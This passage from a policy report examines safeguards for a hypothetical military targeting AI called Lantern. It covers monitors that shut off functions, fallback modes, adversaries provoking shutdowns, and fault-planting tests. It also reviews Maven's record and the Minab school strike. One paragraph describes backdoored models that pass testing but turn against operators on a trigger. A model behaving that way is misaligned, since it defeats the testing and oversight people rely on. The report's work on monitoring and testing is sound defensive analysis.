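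| Who may switch it on again | The crew leader, after test signals pass | A commander and a test officer together, after a run of checked cases | The same two people, after a comparison with recent video |

A trip also casts doubt on the function's earlier output. If nomination trips ten days after the model began to fail, the strike list contains ten days of suspect targets, some of which officers may already have approved. Lantern should return all the suspect targets to analysts, including the approved ones. The cumulative-sum test helps date the failure, because the last time its total was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the error rate rose.

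### Run-time assurance

Aircraft engineers use run-time assurance to take control away from software they cannot fully trust. A monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one before the machine reaches a state from which it can't recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the method as a complement to testing, since no test program covers every condition a system will meet. The Boeing 777 uses a version of it, with a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design (*Certified Control*, 2021).

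The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

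The engineers who designed the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because pilots would switch off a system that got in their way. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that having this option made them trust it more.

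The method can also work with neural networks. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) had neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but checks during flight prevented every collision.

### Why it suits flying better than identifying targets

A computer can predict a collision with the ground from altitude, speed and a terrain map, and the same pull-up is the right response in nearly every case. Neither is true of target identification. No simple, trusted program can determine whether a building is a clinic or a command post, and if one could, Lantern wouldn't need AI for the task.

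*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for self-driving cars in which a trusted backup uses laser ranging to detect obstacles. The designers can prove that the backup will detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. It does not classify what it detects, and its only response is a full stop. That is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting anything solid, but an air defense crew has to know whether an object is a missile or an airliner.

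Most of the research is limited to conditions that a computer can calculate. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions. The paper adds checks on whether a car can still complete its route and avoid restricted areas, which a computer can also calculate.

Lantern can still use the method for rules that a short program can apply. The program can block any nomination that is on the no-strike list, lacks a second source or rests on evidence older than the limit. It can guarantee that no nomination breaks these rules, but not that the target is labeled correctly. The fixed-rule alarm resembles the car's obstacle detector because it reports that something fast is approaching and leaves the crew to identify it.

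The backup also has to be independent of the system it replaces. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends that designers examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors and communications, and show that the monitor detects a hazard early enough for the fallback to work. A second copy of Lantern's model would not be independent, because it would make the same mistakes as the original. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault common to every identical copy, and the established defense is a backup of a different design.

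### How much to switch off

Shutting down only the affected part of the automation can leave the number of threats found almost unchanged. Suppose a sensor fault corrupts Lantern's tracks in one of eight equal sectors, and staff can screen 3,000 of the 10,000 daily tracks by hand, recognizing 90 percent of the threats among them. With setting A and reviewers who dismiss one true alert in ten, the crew normally finds about 16 of the 20 threats. If the crew shuts down everything, the staff find about 5. If it shuts down only the faulty sector, it still finds about 14 in the other seven. The staff then have time to screen all 1,250 tracks in the eighth, where they find about 2 more, bringing the total back to about 16.

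Switching off only the faulty part works only if someone knows where the fault is. When engineers can't tell whether a wrong nomination came from a camera, a database or the model, all nominations that rely on any of those parts should stop until the engineers find the source. Threat warning should stay on wherever there is no specific evidence against it. By this standard, the 2003 order that barred every Patriot battery from firing without permission was too broad.

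Switching off one model while keeping the rest of the platform is hard. In 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's Claude from military systems within six months. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it had used Anthropic's coding tool to build some of the workflows. One contractor's chief executive thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

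The switch went faster than that for Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Even so, a replacement that takes months can't serve as a fallback when a model starts to fail during a battle.

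Wei and Shu recommend preparing for such a removal from the start. All models would deliver their output in a common format, so staff could replace one without rebuilding the software around it. The armed forces would also control when a model changes and keep the right to return to an earlier version. Wei and Shu accept that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that continues, but they call it brittle if nothing can replace the model. Returning to an earlier version is quick and helps when an update caused the fault, but not when an opponent's new tactics defeat both versions.

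### The cost of shutting down threat warning

The staff who screen 3,000 tracks by hand find 27 percent of the 20 threats, or about 5, because only about 6 threats are among those tracks. A full shutdown therefore leads to more detections only if the team working with Lantern finds fewer than 27 percent. If reviewers dismiss one true alert in ten, Lantern's own hit rate would have to fall from 90 percent to below 30 percent for that to happen.

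Even this overstates the case for a shutdown, because it assumes that the team with Lantern looks only at alerts. At two minutes each, checking 118 alerts takes about four hours, while screening 3,000 tracks takes 100 hours. The same staff could check every alert and spend the remaining 96 hours on other tracks. The table shows how many of the 20 threats they would find.

| Lantern's condition | Crew checks alerts only | Crew checks alerts and screens other tracks | Lantern is off, staff screen 3,000 tracks |
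|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 | 17 | 5 |
| Half of its true alerts lost | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Three quarters lost | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| All lost | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A crew that checks the alarm's alerts and also looks elsewhere loses almost nothing by leaving a failing alarm on. But people may not look elsewhere while the alarm appears to work. The students in Dixon's experiment did, but they knew in advance that their alarm missed failures. When threat warning trips, Lantern should therefore warn staff that it is missing threats, start the fixed-rule alarm and direct them to screen tracks. Switching the AI off completely makes sense if an opponent controls what it displays, or if it raises so many false alerts that its list is no better than a random selection of tracks.

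A better fallback makes an earlier shutdown worthwhile. If the fixed-rule alarm and its reviewers found 60 percent of threats, the break-even point would rise from 27 to 60 percent. This is the main benefit of fail-operational design, which is expensive because it requires a second sensor, separate software and trained staff. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that added safety systems bring more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. The expense is usually justified for a warning function, but target nomination needs much less backup because it can simply stop.

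### When a shutdown mostly costs time

Suppose Lantern nominates 100 targets a day for planned strikes and its error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent. That adds ten wrong nominations a day. If reviewers catch nine of them, there is one extra wrongful strike a day. Holding all nominations for a day would prevent it but delay about 100 planned strikes. If a commander considers one wrongful strike as bad as delaying 1,000 valid ones by a day, the hold is worthwhile when the chance that the model has failed exceeds 10 percent.

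The monitor for nominations can therefore trip on much weaker evidence than the one for threat warning. With ten nominations checked each day, a trip level of 3.5 in the cumulative-sum test causes a false trip about every 100 days. Lowering the level to 2.8 would cause one about every 50 days but detect a real failure about a day sooner, which would avoid ten wrong nominations. If each false trip switches nomination off for a day, it would be off without cause 2 percent of the time, which is acceptable when the targets are buildings.

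Analysts who can build only ten target nominations a day by hand should work on mobile launchers first and leave buildings for later.

### Switching back on

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending an intervention. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger signal disappears, while a latched one waits for a separate condition, such as a person's assessment of the problem. The ground-collision system holds its maneuver until the aircraft's path is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

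Target nomination should be latched, so that once switched off it stays off until someone resets it. Otherwise the monitor might switch it on and off several times a day as the evidence hovered around the limit. After a repair, Lantern can run in shadow mode, with only the test staff seeing its nominations. If the error rate is back at 5 percent, it will take about 60 checked nominations on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of that rate over 15 percent, though 27 correct ones in a row would be enough. At 20 checks a day, the test would usually take about three days.

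If an opponent caused the failure, good results are not enough, because the opponent may only have paused the deception. The test officer should also rerun the cases Lantern got wrong and require an explanation of the failure. This officer should not be responsible for the number of targets, because a commander short of targets has a reason to accept weak evidence.

Threat warning needs to be restored faster. If the fallback finds 5 threats and the repaired system would probably find 16, waiting three days for proof that the repair worked would do more harm than restoring the system early. The crew leader can switch it back on once it passes a check with test signals, with the fixed-rule alarm still running and staff still screening tracks for the first day.

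### Shutdowns that an opponent provokes

An opponent who learns what trips the monitor may trip it on purpose, perhaps by jamming a sensor or flying decoys just before an attack. Two provocations a day would keep threat warning off permanently if restoring it takes 12 hours, but for only one hour a day if restoring it takes 30 minutes. Shutting down only the affected sector limits the damage further, because jamming there leaves threat warning running in the others.

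How much an opponent gains by provoking a full shutdown depends on the quality of the fallback. If staff find 16 threats with the automation and 5 without it, the shutdown hides 11 more attackers. If the fallback finds 12, it hides only 4 more. Designers should assume that an attack will follow a shutdown and judge the fallback by how it performs during that attack.

Removing the monitor would not solve the problem, because an opponent who can distort the inputs enough to trip it could then use the same distortion to mislead the crew unnoticed. For nominations, the monitor can rely mainly on cases that analysts have checked against separate sources, because these are harder for an opponent to fake than a strange sensor reading. If the monitor trips repeatedly without any confirmed failure, a person should decide whether the next trip takes effect, so that the opponent no longer controls the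 switch directly.

### Sudden handover and unpractised staff

A shutdown can itself cause an accident, as it did on Air France Flight 447. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the timing. At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot lost its airspeed data and disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a different mode. The captain was resting, and within a minute the two copilots had flown the aircraft outside its safe limits. When the captain returned after about a minute and a half, the aircraft was in a stall. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

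On Air France Flight 447, the loss of airspeed data was temporary and a procedure existed for it, but the crew never connected the problem to the procedure. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without effect. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* adds that the normal computerized protections would have prevented the stall if they had stayed on. The same fault had disabled both the autopilot and these protections against pilot error.

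When Lantern trips, its screen should show what has failed, what still works and which procedure to begin. If one function fails, the others should keep running. For example, if the AI stops classifying tracks, the altitude readout, the alarm and the weapon lock should all stay as they were.

The calculation for threat warning was also based on staff who were good at working by hand. If, after a year without practice, they can screen only 1,500 tracks and recognize 70 percent of the threats among them, they will find 2 of the 20 threats instead of 5. The break-even point then falls from 27 percent to about 11 percent, so the staff would do better with a badly broken system than by hand.

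Pressure to use AI everywhere can make this worse. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in any product they haven't run through AI at least once. The official was discussing a general-purpose chatbot platform, where the rule may help people learn. In a targeting cell, the same rule would remove the practice in working without AI that staff need when the system is switched off.

Lantern's brigade could have a second crew work without the AI for four hours every week while the main crew keeps using it. This would take extra staff time, but the brigade would not lose any warnings. Comparing the two crews' results would also show how many threats the fallback finds, and commanders could use that figure to set the trip level.

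### Finding a compromise during a crisis

Hoffman and Kim raise a different danger in a policy brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. If leaders discover in a crisis that someone has tampered with an AI system, they may doubt whether their most important capabilities will work or survive. If war already seems imminent, they may then escalate deliberately. For instance, a commander who loses Lantern might want to strike the enemy's launchers while the brigade still can.

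Failing to discover the tampering would be no safer, because the false information could also lead to escalation. A fallback reduces the pressure if leaders know about it and trust it. "We have lost target nomination, but missile warning is running on a separate sensor" is much less alarming than "the system is compromised." Engineers should be able to give the first kind of report within minutes, so they need to work out in advance which functions share data, networks and suppliers.

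CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in development and testing so that they can recognize failures. It also recommends that people handle some questions themselves, such as what an adversary intends, and that states limit operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is high. Involving senior decision-makers is the easiest of these measures for a single country to adopt. An exercise in which a commander loses the AI during a simulated crisis would show whether the fallback makes a hasty decision less likely.

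### A mandatory pause after grave civilian harm

All the shutoff triggers described so far depend on commanders being willing to use them. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) wants Congress to make one automatic. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend use of the relevant system in comparable missions, followed by an independent review of the data and the approval process and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson points out that the House defense bill would not create such an automatic pause.

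The trigger has a practical advantage over a statistical monitor because one grave incident is enough to activate it. It also doesn't require proof that the AI was at fault. The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played in the strike on the Minab school, so a rule that required this information might never have taken effect.

Hudson compares the rule to an error budget in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. But the existing service keeps running, so a military equivalent would only freeze updates and new uses. Hudson's suspension is stricter, and its effect depends on what "comparable missions" means. He writes that Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran, so suspending it for every planned strike would have stopped most of the campaign. Limiting the pause to strikes that relied on the same database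 or approval procedure would be easier to defend. Missile warning should be exempt, since switching it off would expose other people to harm.

Pausing only the software may not address the cause of a mistaken strike. Analysts who keep choosing targets by hand from the same outdated records can repeat the mistake, though more slowly. The suspension should therefore also cover the records and approval steps behind the strike until reviewers have examined them. A body outside the chain of command should judge whether the evidence is credible, because a commander in the middle of a campaign has a strong reason to find it insufficient. An opponent has an incentive to invent incidents, so the rule needs a short deadline for checking each report. The pause should begin at that deadline unless the check has refuted the report.

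## Testing whether the safeguards work

Lantern's safeguards could each pass their own tests and still fail as a system. For instance, the monitor may trip on time, but a tired crew may mistake its message for a routine fault. Testers therefore have to evaluate the crew and the software together, on the screens and data links they would use in war.

The exercise also has to run at a realistic pace. Reviewers who catch nine in ten wrong nominations when they review five nominations an hour may catch far fewer when they review 40 an hour late in a long shift. If commanders want 340 targets a day, as in Iran, the exercise should run at that rate for several days. A crew should not work faster in war than it did in the exercise it passed.

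The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), also wants to know how much workload, fatigue and frustration a system causes its operators. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says surveys are often the only way to find out. But people can't report errors they never noticed, so testers have to count errors directly.

### Planting faults

Real faults are too rare and too hard to confirm afterward to rely on for testing, so testers plant them. For Lantern they might freeze a drone feed on its last image, copy one mistaken report into three databases, give a ten-year-old record a fresh edit date, or corrupt one radar sector. The crew knows faults may come, but not which ones or when. Some days should have no faults so that testers can count false trips. A second crew should work through the same days without the AI to show whether the software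 makes the brigade safer.

| Measure | What testers record | How a careless test flatters the system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | Share of planted wrong nominations that reviewers refuse, and share of valid ones they refuse | The planted errors are obvious |
| Time to stop an action | Seconds from the first visible sign of a mistake until the weapon acknowledges the abort | The clock starts when the officer presses the button |
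| False trips | Trips per 100 days without a fault | The test has only a few such days |
| Delay before the crew notices a real fault | Hours, and the number of nominations approved in the meantime | Every planted fault crashes the software |
| Performance in the fallback mode | Threats found and wrong nominations approved, from the minute of the handover | The best crew is on duty and expects the handover |

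The first row needs both shares because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error. For stopping times, the slow cases matter more than the average. Suppose an abort has to reach a missile within 60 seconds. If nine aborts take 30 seconds and the tenth takes 120, the average is 39 seconds, but one strike in ten still goes ahead.

Testers should also take all the measurements at the same settings. Otherwise, a supplier could report the delay at a low trip level and the false trips at a high one, a combination the system can't achieve at any single setting.

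Much of this testing has to happen in simulation. DOT&E accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible, but it wants testers to keep checking simulations against physical tests. Until they have done so, a clean record in the simulator is not evidence that the safeguards will work in the field.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose reviewers refuse all 300 of 300 planted wrong nominations. Their true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

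(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1 percent after 300 clean trials and about 10 percent after 30.

A one percent failure rate would mean 135 failures across the 13,500 American strikes in Iran that Hudson cites. To show that a failure would occur less than once in 13,500 strikes, testers would need about 40,500 trials without a failure. At half an hour per review, that is roughly ten years of work for one person.

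Planting errors greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If 5 percent of Lantern's nominations are wrong and reviewers miss fewer than 1 percent of those, then fewer than 0.05 percent of all nominations, or about 7 in 13,500, end in a wrong approval. Showing this would take 300 trials without a wrong approval if each contained a planted error, compared with 6,000 using ordinary nominations. Testing with planted errors depends on the 5 percent figure being right and on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. The second assumption is more doubtful.

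A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so testers would then need about 470 trials to support the same 1 percent limit on the failure rate. They must also report every attempt. A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A supplier who repeats the whole test 14 times and submits the best result has about an even chance of passing with that system.

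The trials also have to be independent. Suppose ten crews each review 30 planted errors, and a badly trained crew tends to miss the same kind of error every time. The test then provides closer to ten independent results than 300. If all ten crews catch every error, that shows only that fewer than about 26 percent of crews would fail.

### When an opponent picks the cases

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the trials, but an enemy can change the mix. Suppose Lantern fails only on launchers under a particular kind of netting, which appear in one of every thousand cases. A random set of 300 trials has a 74 percent chance of including none of them, and testers would then correctly conclude that Lantern fails less than 1 percent of the time. If the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the netting on every launcher, Lantern will miss all of them.

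Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a worse case, in which someone has tampered with a model so that it behaves normally in testing but acts against its operators when a specific trigger appears. Research suggests this behavior can persist through standard safety measures, including adversarial testing. Ordinary trials won't reveal it, however many are run, if none of them contains the trigger.

Testers should therefore also employ a team that tries to defeat Lantern, with knowledge of its design and time to learn from failed attempts. The useful results are the effort a successful deception took and the time the crew needed to notice it. If the team fails for two weeks, testers learn that two weeks were not enough for that team, but they can't calculate from this the probability that another opponent would succeed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such stress tests run on simulated "military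 ranges," including situations with time pressure and a risk of escalation.

The test should give more weight to how long the crew takes to notice a failure than to the failure rate, because a determined opponent will probably find some weakness. The team should repeat the test whenever the model, the monitor or the enemy's tactics change.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. For Lantern, the main claim might be that target nomination is safe enough for planned strikes on buildings around the port, at up to 100 nominations a day. Each row of the hazard table then gets a supporting claim, with its evidence, its assumptions and the changes that would invalidate it.

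In the example of the clinic that appears as a command post because of an old record, a short program blocks nominations based on outdated evidence. The claim that no such nomination can reach the strike list rests on this program, an engineer's proof that it works for every possible date, and a test in which it blocked 300 planted records. The argument assumes that analysts entered the observation dates correctly. Connecting a new database would invalidate the argument until someone had checked the dates there.

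The proof matters because testers relying on trials alone would need three million trials without a failure to show that the failure is rarer than one in a million. Nuclear weapon designers avoid needing so many trials by arguing partly from how parts such as the weaklink behave in a fire. Similar arguments can be made about Lantern's fixed rules but mostly not about its classifier, so claims about the classifier have to rest on tests and on the people and rules around it.

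Safety cases can also turn into paperwork that defends a conclusion everyone already holds. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. An evaluator who doesn't answer to the project should therefore try to break the argument, and should refuse to accept the following as evidence:

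- The model's own confidence scores, which were far too high in the Air Force test from 2021.
- The share of recommendations that officers approved, since they may approve nearly everything.
- One accuracy figure for all conditions, or results from an earlier version of the model.
- Gains in speed or in the number of targets.
- A lack of known incidents, unless somebody looked for them and had the access to find them.
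- The presence of a human in the loop, without measurements of how many errors that person catches.

The Pentagon should also accredit models for particular uses on statistical evidence instead of issuing a blanket approval, as a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. A model that finds launchers in a desert may be useless for telling a clinic from a command post. The essay's claim that the best-performing AI is the safest is less convincing, because in the Naval Postgraduate School's simulations of a laser used against drones, the more accurate algorithm made the more dangerous errors.

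### American testing in 2026

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing its AI. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, sets the timetable, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025):

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | A team from across the department to oversee AI assessment |
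| January 1, 2027 | Organizations to lead on AI in each functional area |
| June 1, 2027 | A standardized assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems |

A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven has more than 100,000 users and almost certainly qualifies, but its assessment could come 22 months after the start of the Iran war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress to fund more testing in the meantime, which makes sense given how heavily the armed forces already use these systems.

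The framework must include performance standards, documentation, test procedures and periods for validating models. The section does not mention operators or fallback modes, so the Pentagon could comply by testing models alone. But the team may add other elements and must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which gives it grounds to test targeting software together with the crews who use it.

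The team's independence is a weak point because the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads it. That officer also has principal responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the department, according to an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

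DOT&E is more independent but has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterward. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 positions by January 2026, so the office has recovered a little. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had canceled or merged some of them.

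GAO credits the reorganization with streamlining some processes but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programs. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Oversight is thinnest for programs on a fast-track acquisition path. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs, according to Military Times (2026).

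Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to prove, before they get a contract, that an AI system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A "model card" would list the tests done, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. The group argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. A supplier is also more likely to disclose a weakness if payment depends on it.

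But a certificate issued before the contract can't cover the crew, the local databases or later updates. A system should need the certificate to enter the exercise with planted faults, and each update should require repeating at least part of that exercise. The proposal would also come too late for Maven unless Congress applied it to renewals.

### Early Maven use in Somalia

Since outsiders rarely see test results, much of the public debate relies on what happened in war. In November 2026 Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis of Maven's first years in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival of Maven's algorithms to December 2017, based on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that month. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven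 Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion but don't show that Maven increased the harm, and Shabibi names other possible causes.

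The main one is that in March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general then in charge of American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof "changed dramatically." Officers further down the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

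The looser rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. Splitting that period at March 2017 would allow a fairer comparison of strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, though the group from those nine months would contain few strikes.

The rise from one in 7 strikes to one in 5 could also be due to chance. These rates correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes in the first period and about 31 of 153 in the second. A gap of this size would arise about one time in four or five even if the true rate had not changed. A study would need more than 450 strikes in each period to have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 14 to 21 percent.

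The count also depends on which strikes it includes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, over a campaign that began in 2007. The four years in the comparison alone total at least 104 deaths, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the comparison probably includes strikes with weaker attribution. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 later strikes used Maven, because that information is classified.

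Manson reports that the first Maven models detected less than 30 percent of objects correctly in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. If mistakes in Somalia attracted little attention, it would be hard to learn from operations there how often the system made them.

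Accuracy scores can miss mistakes in how people interpret a detection. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and his two friends were farm workers driving home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, people drew the wrong conclusion about the vehicle, but a test of vehicle detection would still score this as a success because the vehicle was there.

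Advocates say this technology protects civilians. In reply to the two publications, a Palantir spokesperson called it critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasizes this protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, although critical of autonomous weapons, calls Maven the clearest example of automation that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. It gives no measurement, and the nearest footnote cites a study from 2016, the year before Maven began.

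The claim could still be true, since software that monitors a site without tiring might detect a school bus that an analyst missed. Testing it would require comparing similar strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and with the same effort to count the dead. Only the Pentagon has the records for that, and it has rarely said which strikes involved AI. One exception was the February 2024 attack on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that Maven's algorithms helped identify those targets. The military later judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

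Evidence on newer versions may be even harder to get. By December 3, 2026, US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, but in 2025 it had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*). Researchers can still collect local reports of deaths, but they can no longer check them against the command's figures.

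## Two failures of 2026 traced step by step: the Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship

The Pentagon has published little about how its targeting systems fail, but journalists have reconstructed two failures from the Iran war, mostly through officials who spoke anonymously. On February 28, an American strike in Minab, in southern Iran, hit a school that military databases still listed as part of a naval base. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report, written with the help of a chatbot, that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. Officials caught the error before anyone boarded.

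### The strike and its victims

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, the school was inside the installation's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). It had therefore looked separate from the base for about ten years before the strike.

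Airwars (2026) collected accounts from survivors and parents. The school was closing because the war had begun, and many parents were first notified half an hour or less before the strike. The first missile hit at about 11:20 a.m. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later, which would have left no time to recognize the mistake and divert the second missile. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that staff had moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that room too. An Iranian education official and the Los Angeles Times counted three strikes instead of two.

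By October, Airwars had identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County had announced 156 deaths, including a six-month-old fetus, which replaced an earlier official total of 168. The two counts are not fully independent, because Airwars used the prosecutor's list and looked for other sources to confirm each name. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Some reports give 168 as the total and others give it as the number of children, so the higher toll may come from confusing the two. Early counts were difficult because about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first.

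The evidence of American responsibility is strong, though the government has not formally accepted it. Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence might have played a part, but suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

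### How the school stayed on the target list

The best-supported cause is an outdated record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, gave Central Command a "target coding" that labeled the school building a military target, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry and quoted in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. People and systems later in the process could have caught the error in at least three ways.

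The earliest chance to catch the error came years before the war, when an analyst noticed changes at the site. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators identified two central failures: the analyst's note was missed, and the military's systems did not exchange data. Without that exchange, a note in one system can't correct a target list that staff build from another.

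Somebody could also have compared old and new satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. Public sources also showed a school there. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that without the image comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

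The last safeguard was a set of alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays a CNN investigation. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes. Two of his sources said they did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

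These accounts seem to conflict, since a warning gives people a reason to doubt the target. Both could be true if the warning showed only that the record was old. Reviewers might then have seen nothing suspicious about the building, while the commanders knew that the evidence was old and accepted the risk. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not released findings that would confirm them.

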